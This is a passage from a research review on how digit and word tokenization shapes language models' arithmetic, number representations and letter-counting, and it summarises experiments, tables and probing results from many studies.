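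The remaining mistakes had a different pattern. With commas, GPT-3.5 got 25 of the 1,300 sums wrong, and in 24 of these a digit was off by one, always the last digit of a token. With plain digits, the same was true of 51 of the 56 mistakes on the easier sums. A carry from the next token would be added to that last digit, so the model had probably missed a carry or added one that wasn't there. It was also much less uncertain than with the fourth digit. It gave most of the probability to two tokens, and the second most likely was correct.

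These regularities are evidence that GPT-3.5 followed a systematic procedure. If it had answered by vaguely recalling similar sums, its errors would not fall so consistently on one digit. It seems to have worked in chunks of three digits and carried between them fairly reliably, but the procedure failed when the chunks of the answer didn't match those of the question.

### Later models

Singh and Strouse repeated the test on newer OpenAI models. The versions of GPT-3.5 from June and November 2023 had as large a gap as the original. GPT-4 started with a smaller gap, which shrank considerably in the June version but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, released that November. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger networks are better at overcoming a bad grouping. This would fit the results if GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4, which they assume without having figures for the models' sizes.

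Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested the effect of grouping without using commas. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers and changed the tokens directly (re-segmentation). The model got 36.5% right with the usual grouping from the left and 70.2% with grouping from the right, although the characters were the same and it was not trained on the second grouping. This rules out any effect of separators and shows that the problem is not limited to OpenAI's models.

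Zheng and colleagues found that models generally answer in their usual segmentation, even when the prompt has an unusual one. Llama therefore probably still grouped the digits of its answers from the left, so they did not line up with the regrouped question. If so, alignment between question and answer can't be the only reason grouping from the right helps. Grouping from the right may also make it easier for the network to line up the two numbers in the question, though GPT-3.5 managed this well enough without help.

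For the larger models of 2025, there are accuracy figures but no comparable test of grouping. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models on 500 additions and subtractions, with up to 15 significant digits and often with decimals. It tested several of them both with their longest reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) and with little or none.

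| Model | Correct, little or no reasoning | Correct, full reasoning | Average tokens with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 5,515 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 84.0% | 3,084 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 3,899 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3.1 use multi-digit tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 use single digits. (Kreitner and colleagues list Qwen3 with the multi-digit models, but the two papers that describe its tokenizer both report single digits.) Without reasoning, the multi-digit models do slightly better in this table, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which uses single digits, beat both with 82.2%. These models differ in so many other ways that neither comparison is strong evidence about the effect of grouping.

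Reasoning could well reduce the effect. A model that can use thousands of tokens can write a number out digit by digit or with commas before adding, much as GPT-3.5 did when prompted to with examples. But Kreitner and colleagues counted the tokens and did not test how the models grouped digits in their reasoning. They also could not rule out that the commercial models secretly used a calculator despite instructions not to. The 2023 experiments give reason to expect a smaller gap in reasoning models, but this remains a prediction until someone tests it by varying how digits are grouped in those models.

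### Grouping the answer during training

Besides changing the input to a trained network, digit chunking changes what a network has to learn, because a model learns by predicting the next token. Baeumel and colleagues explain this with the sum 347 + 231 = 578. If 578 is one token, the network has to work out all three digits in a single step, and training penalises 568 as a wrong token without indicating which digit was wrong. If the answer is split into 5/7/8, the network gets a separate correction for each digit and can use the digits it has already written. A random guess is equally likely to get the whole answer right either way, since (1/10)³ = 1/1000, but the second task is easier to learn in steps.

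In one experiment, small networks with about 3.4 million parameters were trained on three-digit additions to separate the effect of the question's tokens from that of the answer's. Each network received the question as either single digits or whole numbers, and gave the answer in one of the same two forms. The digits were also reversed, so that the units came first and no digit depended on a carry from a later one. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best versions of each network.

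| Question | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the form of the answer matters most. They base this mainly on training under one group of settings, where networks with the same form of answer learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy. Results from the best versions of the networks support this conclusion less clearly. Among those that answered with a whole number, the ones that read single digits did far better than the ones that read whole numbers, so the form of the question mattered too.

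The evidence from inside the networks supports their conclusion better. Just before answering, the networks that wrote one digit at a time had worked out only the first digit, while those that wrote whole numbers had worked out all three. This difference depended on the format of the answer, regardless of the format of the question. The experiment is very small, and commercial models also go through later training that rewards whole solutions, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

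### What matching by errors would get wrong

On plain digits, GPT-3.5 failed almost every time the answer was longer than the numbers being added. With commas, it made at most 25 mistakes on the same 400 sums, so it could handle the final carry. A researcher who saw only the plain-digit results could wrongly conclude from the pattern of errors that GPT-3.5's concept of addition lacks this carry.

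Two models that both group digits from the left could look more alike than they are. Imagine two models with GPT-3.5's accuracy on each kind of sum, 8.25% on the 400 with longer answers and 93.8% on the other 900, whose mistakes are otherwise independent. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the correlation between their answers is

r = w<sub>1</sub>w<sub>2</sub>(p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)² / (p(1 − p)) ≈ 0.213 · 0.855² / (0.675 · 0.325) ≈ 0.71

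Here w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> are the shares of the two kinds of sum, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> the accuracies on them, and p the overall accuracy. The correlation of 0.71 arises entirely because both models are less accurate on the same kind of sum, so it is not good evidence for a shared concept. If commas removed that gap in accuracy and the remaining mistakes were still independent, the correlation would fall to about zero.

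The result also depends on how the researcher scores mistakes. Two models with GPT-3.5's problem would usually get the same digit wrong, but they would often write different wrong digits, because each produces that digit more or less at random. They would look very similar if the researcher compared the positions of their errors, but much less similar if the researcher compared their exact wrong answers.

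Researchers rarely report how their models split numbers, which readers need to know to check for this effect. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models with single-digit and multi-digit tokens without pointing out the difference. They do not claim that this invalidates the 83 papers, because the effect may range from negligible to decisive depending on the paper.

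Different tokenization does not always lead to different behaviour. *Language Models Compare Quantities* found much the same patterns in Qwen3 and Olmo 3 when the models compared measurements in different units, although one mostly splits numbers into single digits and the other into groups of three.

The fourth-digit error is also useful evidence about how GPT-3.5 adds when it receives digits in threes from the left, and another model that makes the same error may well use a similar procedure. But a procedure that fails under one grouping is weak evidence about the concept of addition, which both models might apply correctly under another. Comparing that concept across the models requires testing them on the same sums in both groupings.

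Even then, some differences may remain. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models with single-digit and multi-digit tokens learn fundamentally different tasks, because only the single-digit models can leave the later digits for later steps.

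## Do models that differ in arithmetic still share number concepts?

Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 added badly when its tokenizer grouped digits from the left, but researchers can infer little from its wrong answers about how it represents numbers. In open models, researchers can study these representations directly by comparing the embeddings of number tokens. Very different models represent numbers partly by the same repeating cycles. But in some experiments, changing the tokenizer kept a network from learning those cycles.

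### Numbers as positions on a circle

On a clock face with ten hours, counting up from 0 moves the hand one step at a time and returns it to the start after ten steps. The numbers 7, 17 and 347 all leave the hand in the same place, so its position gives only a number's last digit. A face with two hours would separate odd from even numbers, and one with five would give the remainder after division by 5. For a cycle of length T, the remainder after dividing a number n by T is called its residue, written n mod T.

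A network can store a position on such a circle as two values, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). A number's embedding seems to contain values like these for several cycle lengths, mixed with other information such as the number's size. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found this pattern in several models' embeddings for the numbers 0 to 520. It also appeared when a version of GPT-2 multiplied. The strongest cycles in the late layers had lengths of about 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, which are 10 divided by 1 through 5, so they all repeat every ten numbers.

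Researchers look for cycles with a Fourier spectrum. Suppose we plot one of the values in the embedding for every number from 0 to 999. If it follows a ten-step cycle, the curve will rise and fall 100 times. The Fourier transform measures how strongly the embeddings oscillate at each frequency ν:

F<sub>ν</sub> = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · e<sup>−2πiνn</sup>

Here e(n) is the embedding of the number n, and N is how many numbers there are. The strength at ν is the squared length of F<sub>ν</sub>. A ten-step cycle produces a peak at ν = 1/10.

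A linear probe tests something different. It is a very simple classifier that receives an embedding and predicts, for example, the last digit. It computes a weighted sum of the embedding's values for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. If this works on numbers that were not in the probe's training set, the residue is present in a form that the network's own layers could easily use. Scores usually take the form of Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

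κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A probe that gets 86.5% of last digits right has a κ of 85%, and one that guesses has a κ of 0.

### Eight models with the same frequencies

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For each model, they computed how similar the embeddings of different numbers were, then correlated these similarities between models. They did the same for 1,000 random tokens that all the vocabularies contained. For every pair of models, the correlation was higher for numbers than for the random tokens, although some of the Phi models matched the others less well.

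Štefánik and colleagues then computed the Fourier spectrum of each model's number embeddings and listed the strongest frequencies. The top 63 were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 after seeing the results, because it was the longest list with perfect agreement. The agreement is still far above chance, since a thousand numbers allow about 500 distinct frequencies and two random lists of 63 would share only about eight.

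The wave-like pattern also continues beyond the embeddings. Probes built from sine waves recovered numbers from the activations of six models as they read recipes, medical codes and maths problems. In most cases the probes were right more than 90% of the time, including on numbers they had not seen in training. The pattern also influences what the models write. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, researchers steered its activations towards the pattern for the right one. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. Because the researchers supplied the right answer, the test doesn't show how the models calculate.

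A model can represent numbers well and still do arithmetic badly. Llama-3.2-3B got 100% of additions right, 90.4% of multiplications and only 5.9% of divisions, all with the same number embeddings. In about a quarter of its wrong multiplications, a probe could find the correct answer in at least one layer. A few of these may be luck, since the probe had a chance at every layer. If a second model divided well, comparing their answers would suggest that the two models have different concepts of number, even though they might differ only in how they divide.

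"Universal" is a little too strong for these results. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found that OLMo 2 32B departs from the wave pattern. The later study left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, including this one, because of hardware limits.

### Does the agreement cross digit-chunking schemes?

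All eight models have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so their agreement can't show whether a model that splits numbers into single digits would represent them the same way. Such a model has no embedding for 347, only embeddings for 3, 4 and 7, so the comparison has to use activations from after the network has processed all three digits.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) compared Llama 3 8B with Mistral 7B, which was chosen because it splits numbers into single digits. The study trained probes to place each digit of a number on a circle, and concluded that both models represent numbers digit by digit in base 10. This is more surprising for Llama, which receives 347 as one token with an arbitrary ID. In Mistral, the hundreds digit is better evidence than the units digit, because the model has to carry it forward from two tokens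 earlier, whereas the units digit is the last token it has read.

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, studied the size of numbers rather than their digits by putting the numbers 4 to 20 into sentences and measuring the distances between the models' activations for them. Llama 3 has a single token for each of these numbers, while Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Phi-3.5 split 10 to 20 into two digits. In all of these models, the distances roughly followed the difference between the numbers' logarithms, so 5 and 10 were about as far apart as 10 and 20. The best rank correlations ranged from 0.60 for Phi-3.5 to 0.92 for Llama 3.

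Cacioli compared each model with a formula, which fit every model better when he added extra distance between numbers below 10 and numbers from 10 upwards. A change in the number of tokens can't be the whole cause, because Llama uses one token on both sides of 10 and its fit improved too. He suggests that such a change makes the gap between the two groups larger. His results at 100 don't support this very well, because Llama also uses one token on both sides of that boundary, yet the extra distance improved its fit more than it did for Mistral, Gemma or Qwen. The study also didn't compare the models with each other, so two models could fit the formula equally well and still differ.

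These studies suggest that models with different digit chunking share something about both digits and size, but their procedures for adding can still differ. *Modular Arithmetic* tested three-digit sums without carries, on which Llama 3 8B scored 100% and Gemma 2 9B, which tokenizes each digit separately, scored 98.5%. Just before the answer, Llama had separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and units. The researchers confirmed this by swapping activations between sums. For example, they replaced the activity of the units neurons during 347 + 231 = 578 with their activity during 261 + 512 = 773. In about half of such trials, only the last digit of the answer changed, which in this example would change 578 to 573.

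At the same point, Gemma had a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that faded after a few layers, and none for the units. It only had to output the 5 there, and presumably computed the units two tokens later. Comparing the models at the same place in the text would therefore show a real difference in activations, even if both eventually did much the same computation.

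The separation between digits is also less complete than this suggests. Baeumel and colleagues found that small networks that wrote answers one digit at a time partly computed later digits in advance when numbers were in the normal order. A carry from the tens can change the hundreds, so the network needs some information about the tens before it can write the first digit. A probe for the second digit was right 29% of the time when the network read single digits and 69% when it read whole numbers, compared with 11–12% when the units came first and no later digit could produce a carry into an earlier one.

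### Why a spike is weak evidence

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found spikes for the cycles of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, models with quite different architectures, and word embeddings from before large language models. The spikes even appeared without any model or concepts, in a plain count of how often each number occurs in a body of text. People write round numbers such as 50 and 100 unusually often, so the counts rise and fall regularly.

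To find out what the spikes meant, they trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text with Llama 3's tokenizer. One was a Transformer, the architecture of most current language models. Another was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Gated DeltaNet is a newer network that also reads in this way. All of them developed spikes, but linear probes gave very different results:

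| Source of the spikes | κ, odd or even | κ, last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| Counts of numbers in the text | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger ten-step cycle than the Transformer, yet the probe could not tell its odd numbers from its even ones. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled the spectrum of the counts, so it had probably learned little about numbers except how common they are. Adding residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, raised the LSTM's scores to 85% and 39%.

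A strong spike can coexist with a useless probe. When the numbers are grouped by last digit, each of the ten groups has an average embedding. Fu and colleagues show that the mean squared distance of these averages from the overall average equals Φ<sub>10</sub>/N, where Φ<sub>10</sub> is the total strength of the spectrum at the frequencies 1/10, 2/10, …, 9/10. A strong ten-step cycle therefore means that the group averages differ, but it doesn't limit how widely the embeddings scatter within each group. If Φ<sub>10</sub> is zero, the averages coincide and no linear probe can beat guessing. However large Φ<sub>10</sub> is, the groups can still overlap so much that no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing.

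Suppose each embedding were a single value, the number's last digit plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The spectrum combines all 1,000 numbers, so the errors would largely cancel and the spike at 1/10 would be about 27 times as strong as the background. A probe has to classify each number separately, so even the best possible one would get only about 14% of last digits right, compared with 10% for guessing.

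Changing the training text separated the two effects further. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with a random one while keeping the overall frequencies, the Transformer still developed the same spikes, but its probe scores fell to chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated passages, κ for the last digit fell from 85% to 29%. Much of what the network learns about last digits therefore comes from the words around the numbers.

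This weakens one part of the case for universal representations. The 63 shared frequencies come from spectra, and models could share at least the main ones because they learned from text with the same round numbers. The similarities between embeddings and the success of the probes are better evidence. Fu and colleagues also ran their own probes on released models, with these results for κ:

| Model | Numbers below 1,000 with their own token | n mod 10 | n mod 3 | n mod 7 |
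|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 819 | 99.9% | −3.5% | −9.4% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 877 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,000 | 99.8% | 34.3% | −7.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 100% | 99.8% | −10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 1,000 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 84.4% |

The last digit is almost perfectly readable in all five models. This holds despite at least one difference in how their tokenizers handle digits, since GPT-2 and Mamba lack tokens for some numbers while the other three have a complete set. The models are also unlikely to be equally good at arithmetic, as they range from a small model from 2019 to one with 671 billion parameters.

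The models differ on remainders after division by 3 and 7. Both Llama models have tokens for all 1,000 numbers, so gaps in the vocabulary can't explain why only the larger one clearly represents remainders after division by 3. This looks like a real difference in what the two models have learned about numbers.

### Numbers that take several tokens

Fu and colleagues extended the test to numbers up to 999,999, using the middle-layer activations at each number's last token. For n mod 10, κ was at least 98% in all seven models they tested. For n mod 1000, it ranged from 88% in Llama-3.2-1B to 99% in GPT-2 XL. They consider this a harder test because the last token does not determine the whole number.

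For some of these residues, though, the last token is enough. It always contains the last digit, which determines n mod 10. When a tokenizer splits 123456 into 123/456, the last token also determines n mod 1000. The network can score high in these cases without combining tokens. The remainder after division by 7 depends on all the digits, and the models scored at chance on it, but most of them were already at chance for numbers that fit in a single token.

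Štefánik and colleagues provide better evidence that models combine the parts of a number. They gave Llama-3.2-1B numbers of two to six tokens in news articles and tried to recover each number's earlier tokens from the activations at its last token. They identified the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the token five places before the last. The activations at the last token therefore contain most of a number below a billion, but seem to lose the beginning of much longer ones.

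### When the tokenizer changes what a network learns

To see whether the tokenizer also affects number concepts during training, Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch only on addition. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits and took up to three tokens. In the other, all numbers and answers were below 1,000 and took one token each. For each task, they trained networks with two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters, and two seeds, which set its random starting values.

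With several tokens, the network has to learn to wrap around at 1,000. Take 456789 + 123456 = 580245, in groups of three:

1. The last tokens give 789 + 456 = 1245.
2. No token stands for 1245, so the network has to write 245 and carry 1.
3. The first tokens give 456 + 123 + 1 = 580.

If the tokens line up by place value, every token of the answer follows the same rule:

c<sub>i</sub> = (a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub>) mod 1000

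Here a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the two input tokens, c<sub>i</sub> is the answer token, and γ<sub>i</sub> is the carry, either 0 or 1. A circle with 1,000 positions suits this task because 245 and 1245 are the same point on it and adding numbers becomes adding angles. Since 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10, a position on this circle also determines the position on circles of those sizes. These networks used the same table for reading and writing tokens, so training them to output the correct residue acted directly on the number embeddings. Both optimizers produced spikes and almost perfect probe scores for the cycles of 2, 5 and 10.

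Sums below 1,000 never wrap around, so the network can solve them with a circle of 1,000 positions, a circle of 1,111 positions or no circle, and training doesn't favour any of these. The spectra varied with the optimizer and the seed, and probe accuracy stayed near chance.

These two tasks differ in more than their tokens. There are only about 500,000 short sums, and each appeared roughly a thousand times in training. A further experiment removed this difference by using six-digit addition for both networks. One tokenizer had tokens of up to three digits, so a six-digit number took two tokens. The other had tokens of up to six digits, so most numbers took one. Only the network with three-digit tokens learned the cycles of 2, 5 and 10. This is the most direct evidence that a tokenizer can change how a network represents numbers. But six-digit tokens also require a vocabulary of about a million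 numbers instead of a thousand, so each token occurs much less often in training, which could also make its embedding harder to learn.

Wrapping around does not seem to be sufficient either. When the researchers trained networks on sums written in base 15, the residues for 3, 5 and 15 became readable. In base 16, no residues did, although digits wrap around there too. The researchers suggest that cycles of 10 and 15 are easier to learn because they break down into smaller independent cycles (2 and 5, or 3 and 5), while a cycle of 16 does not.

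The embeddings of the network with six-digit tokens lack the ten-step cycle altogether, so the network is not failing to access a concept it has. If another network has that cycle, the tokenizer has caused the two to differ in a concept. Treating every effect of tokenization as a nuisance to remove would hide this difference.

Answers alone might not reveal the difference. One of the networks trained on sums below 1,000 learned to solve sums it had not seen, even though a linear probe could not read the last digit from its number embeddings. Its later layers may have computed the last digit another way. Anyone comparing only its answers with those of a network that has the ten-step cycle could easily conclude that both represent numbers the same way.

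It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary language models, which can also learn about last digits from the text around numbers. Fu and colleagues varied the size of number tokens only in networks trained purely on addition. A direct test would be to train two language models on the same ordinary text, one with single-digit tokens and one with three-digit tokens, and compare their activations after each has read all the digits of a number.

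## Do letter-counting and spelling errors show a different concept of a word?

Tokens hide the letters of a word much as they hide the digits of a number. In 2024, GPT-4o and other models became known for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. Counting letters takes several steps, none of which requires knowing what a strawberry is, so a model that answers two and a model that correctly answers three may still have the same concept of the word.

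### What a model needs to know

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into str/aw/berry, while GPT-4o's splits it into st/raw/berry. Either way, the network can learn only from training that "berry" contains two r's. It also has to learn the spelling of many tokens separately. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways "strawberry" can appear in a text, for example in capitals or after a bracket. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens to encode them. Its vocabulary also contains 11 versions of "apple".

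Language models can learn how words are spelled from text that spells them out letter by letter. They can also learn from variation in how tokenizers split related strings. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Kaushal and Mahowald that attributes much of what models know about letters to this variation. That knowledge is far from complete, especially in small models. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used models with about 7 billion parameters because models with about 3 billion could not spell single tokens accurately enough.

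Once the model knows the letters of each token, it has to find the ones that match the question and add them up. If n<sub>r</sub>(t) is the number of r's in token t, the answer for a word with the tokens t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>, … is

n<sub>r</sub>(word) = n<sub>r</sub>(t<sub>1</sub>) + n<sub>r</sub>(t<sub>2</sub>) + …

For GPT-4o's tokens, this gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. A model that encoded only whether each token contains an r, and not how many, would get 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, the famous wrong answer. GPT-4's tokens would lead to the same mistake. A model could also make this mistake by encoding all the letters but adding them wrongly, or by giving a number that is usually right without counting.

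### The same string in four formats

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, changed the tokens while keeping the counting task the same. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, so their accuracies are of historical interest, but the design is still useful for separating knowledge of letters from counting.

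They generated random strings of a's and b's, 1,000 in each of three length ranges, and asked how many times one of the letters occurred. Each string appeared in four formats. In one condition the model answered directly, and in the other it had to write a running count after every letter. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini counted the a's correctly.

| Format | Typical token | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, step by step | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, step by step |
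|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abba | two to four letters | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| a b b a | a letter with a space | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| a, b, b, a | a letter with a separator | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | a letter alone | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

When the model counted step by step, giving each letter its own token raised accuracy on the shorter strings from 45.7% to 96.8%. The model could count to 20, but with plain strings it often could not tell which letters to count. This is an access failure like the one that commas fixed in GPT-3.5's addition.

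Giving each letter its own token helped much less when the model answered directly. On the longer strings, accuracy was only 7.9% even with separate letters, so counting must have been the obstacle. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can update a count only a limited number of times before it answers. Writing the count down avoids this limit, but only if the model can identify the letters. With long plain strings, step-by-step counting did worse than a direct answer, and all the errors in counting a's were undercounts, which is consistent with a model that misses letters inside its tokens.

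Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, but its accuracy also depended on how the string was tokenized. On the longer strings, it counted the a's correctly 50.6% of the time in the plain format, 91.4% with commas and 87.3% with quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that quotation marks did slightly worse than commas because the many extra tokens made the reasoning too long.

Uzan and Pinter object to such separators because they lengthen the input and make it unlike the model's training text. Both effects would normally lower accuracy, so they can't easily explain the large gains. A bigger problem is that random strings aren't words. A model may have seen "strawberry" spelled out many times, but it has probably never seen a particular string of 30 a's and b's. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much tokens matter for ordinary words.

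### Evidence from real words

Two other studies from 2024 used real words and concluded that tokenization was not the main problem. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to list every letter in each of 10,000 words, with its count. GPT-4o got at least one count wrong in 17% of the words, while the four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters did so in 63% to 74%.

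The models seldom listed letters that were not in the word, and they usually counted a letter correctly if it occurred only once. Most errors involved letters that occurred more than once. Errors correlated with the number of repeated letters in a word at 0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model, and with the number of tokens at 0.14 to 0.30. Word frequency made practically no difference.

Fu and colleagues also took letters that occurred exactly twice in a word and compared error rates when both copies were in the same token and when they were in different tokens. If a model represented only whether a token contains a letter, it would miss one copy when both were in the same token, but not when they were in different tokens. The error rates were similar, which is strong evidence against the explanation that models miscount the r's in "strawberry" because two of them are in the same token.

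This comparison tests whether it matters how the copies of a letter are distributed among tokens. It can't show what would happen if the model received every letter separately, because all the words kept their canonical segmentation. It also can't show that the models were counting. As Fu and colleagues point out, most letters occur in a given word either once or not at all, so a model may have learned to answer 0 or 1 without counting. Such a model would do well on single letters and badly on repeated ones.

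Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested nine models on 500 words with four tasks: counting a given letter, recognising a substring, counting all the letters, and counting the distinct letters. In one test, they forced the tokenizer to split the word into single-letter tokens and left the rest of the question unchanged. This re-segments the word without adding separators. The models did about as well as before or worse, so Xu and Ma reject tokenization as the cause of the errors.

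Their letter-counting task is a poor test of repeated letters, however. The letter to be counted occurred at least once in every word and 1.22 times on average, so at most 22% of the words contained it more than once. Always answering "1" would have been right at least 78% of the time. The eight open models scored only 27.2% to 60.8%, so they must often have made mistakes on letters that occurred once. Llama 3, for example, counted two a's in "confusable".

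The wording of the question also had a large effect. Across six versions, Llama 3's accuracy on the same words ranged from 22.4% to 55.4%, and GPT-4o's ranged from 82.4% to 93.4%. Two models could easily seem to differ in their knowledge of spelling because one handles a particular phrasing badly.

### Do the findings conflict?

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Zhang and colleagues found that tokenization had the largest effect when the model counted step by step. Xu and Ma tested single-letter tokens without asking for reasoning, so having to count in one go may still have limited accuracy. When they did ask for reasoning, with ordinary tokens, GPT-4o came close to 100% on all four tasks, presumably because it could spell out the words and then count the letters. GPT-4o mini could not do this reliably with random strings.

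Splitting short strings into separate letters helped GPT-4o mini even when it answered directly, but splitting words, which are also short, did not help Xu and Ma's models. Those models may already have known the letters of common words. Or the unfamiliar input may have cancelled any benefit, since the models had rarely seen words as single-letter tokens in training. The second possibility makes Xu and Ma's rejection of tokenization as an explanation too strong. Their test also covers only how tokenization affects a trained model, and the tokenizer may have made spelling harder to learn during training.

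Uzan and Pinter examined this disagreement with a much larger test that left the input unchanged. They asked seven models about 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and correlated correct answers with properties of the strings and their tokens. Accuracy at counting a letter hardly correlated with the number of tokens (−0.05 on average), but it tended to fall as the true count rose (−0.31).

The models counted a letter correctly 77.3% of the time on average, but located its first occurrence only 43.6% of the time and its last occurrence 32.4%. Tokens also mattered more for locating letters than for counting them, apparently because a long token obscures where its letters are. For GPT-4o, the best of the models, the length of the token containing the letter was the strongest predictor of errors, with correlations of about −0.25 in both location tasks. These are correlations within each model's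 ordinary segmentation, so they don't show how the models would do if words were split into single letters.

Uzan and Pinter also compared which questions different models got wrong. They divided the number of questions that both models missed by the number that at least one of them missed. For counting, this overlap was negligible. For finding the last occurrence, it was substantial, which they take as a sign of consistent failure cases. But a high error rate produces overlap by itself. If two models each fail on a share p of the questions, independently of each other, the expected overlap is about

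p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

With the average error rates, this gives 0.13 for counting and 0.51 for finding the last occurrence. The models' high error rates alone could therefore produce much of the overlap. Correlating their errors would be a better comparison.

### Letter counts inside the network

A model may have information about letters that its answers don't reveal. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for such information in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" without reasoning first. The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Most of the models did little better. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" nearly every time, while the Llama base models spread their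 answers about evenly.

The researchers then trained linear probes to read the letter counts from the models' activations. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words they had not seen in training. This was true whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes' accuracy was highest for the letters within single tokens and dropped below 80% at the end of the question, where the model has to produce its answer.

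Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right answer but suppress it in their last layers. They have better evidence for the computation than for the suppression. To measure suppression, they tracked the probabilities of the possible answers from layer to layer, but only for questions that the model got wrong. In such a sample, a wrong answer is always the most probable by the end, so we should expect some decline in the correct answer's probability. The probes also don't show that the model computed the answer to the question. The probes had a separate training set for each letter, whereas the model has to pick out the right letter from the question and carry its count to the end.

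Still, the probes are good evidence that the networks contained much more information about spelling than was evident from their answers. The probes could read this information under the ordinary segmentation, so the errors do not yet show an access failure caused by segmentation. The models may instead have trouble using the information. If Qwen answers "1" and Llama answers "3", they may have much the same information about the word's letters and differ only in how they guess.

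### Adding spelling to the embeddings

Rabe and colleagues instead made the letters available from the start of training. In their method, the embedding of each token also depends on its bytes (for English text, one byte is one character). The new embedding is the average of the usual one and a spelling part:

e(t) = ½ · [ e<sub>token</sub>(t) + (1/α) · Σ R<sub>i</sub> e(b<sub>i</sub>) ]

Here b<sub>i</sub> is the token's i-th byte, e(b<sub>i</sub>) is a learned embedding for that byte, and R<sub>i</sub> is a rotation that marks its position. The sum covers the first 16 bytes, and α scales it to about the size of an ordinary embedding. The embeddings of "than" and "thanks" would therefore share a part from the start of training, unlike in an ordinary embedding table.

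The researchers trained models with 44 to 816 million parameters, with and without the spelling part. For each size, both versions had the same tokenizer and received the same text in the same order. Any consistent difference should therefore come from the embeddings. The largest models scored as follows on a new spelling test:

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
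| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write the word backwards | 0% | 0% |

Counting accuracy more than doubled, so a lack of information about letters was at least part of the problem. But the model still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong, so having the letters is not enough. Both versions usually wrote the word forwards when asked to reverse it. They evidently had some information about its spelling but could not carry out the instruction.

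Rabe and colleagues also found that the new embeddings improved the prediction of ordinary text about as much as 8% more computation would. Most of that improvement may have little to do with spelling, because the error measure fell from 2.912 to 2.897 with the correct spellings and to 2.901 when each token received the spelling of a random other token. The results on the spelling test are therefore better evidence about letters than the general improvement is.

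### Training on the famous question

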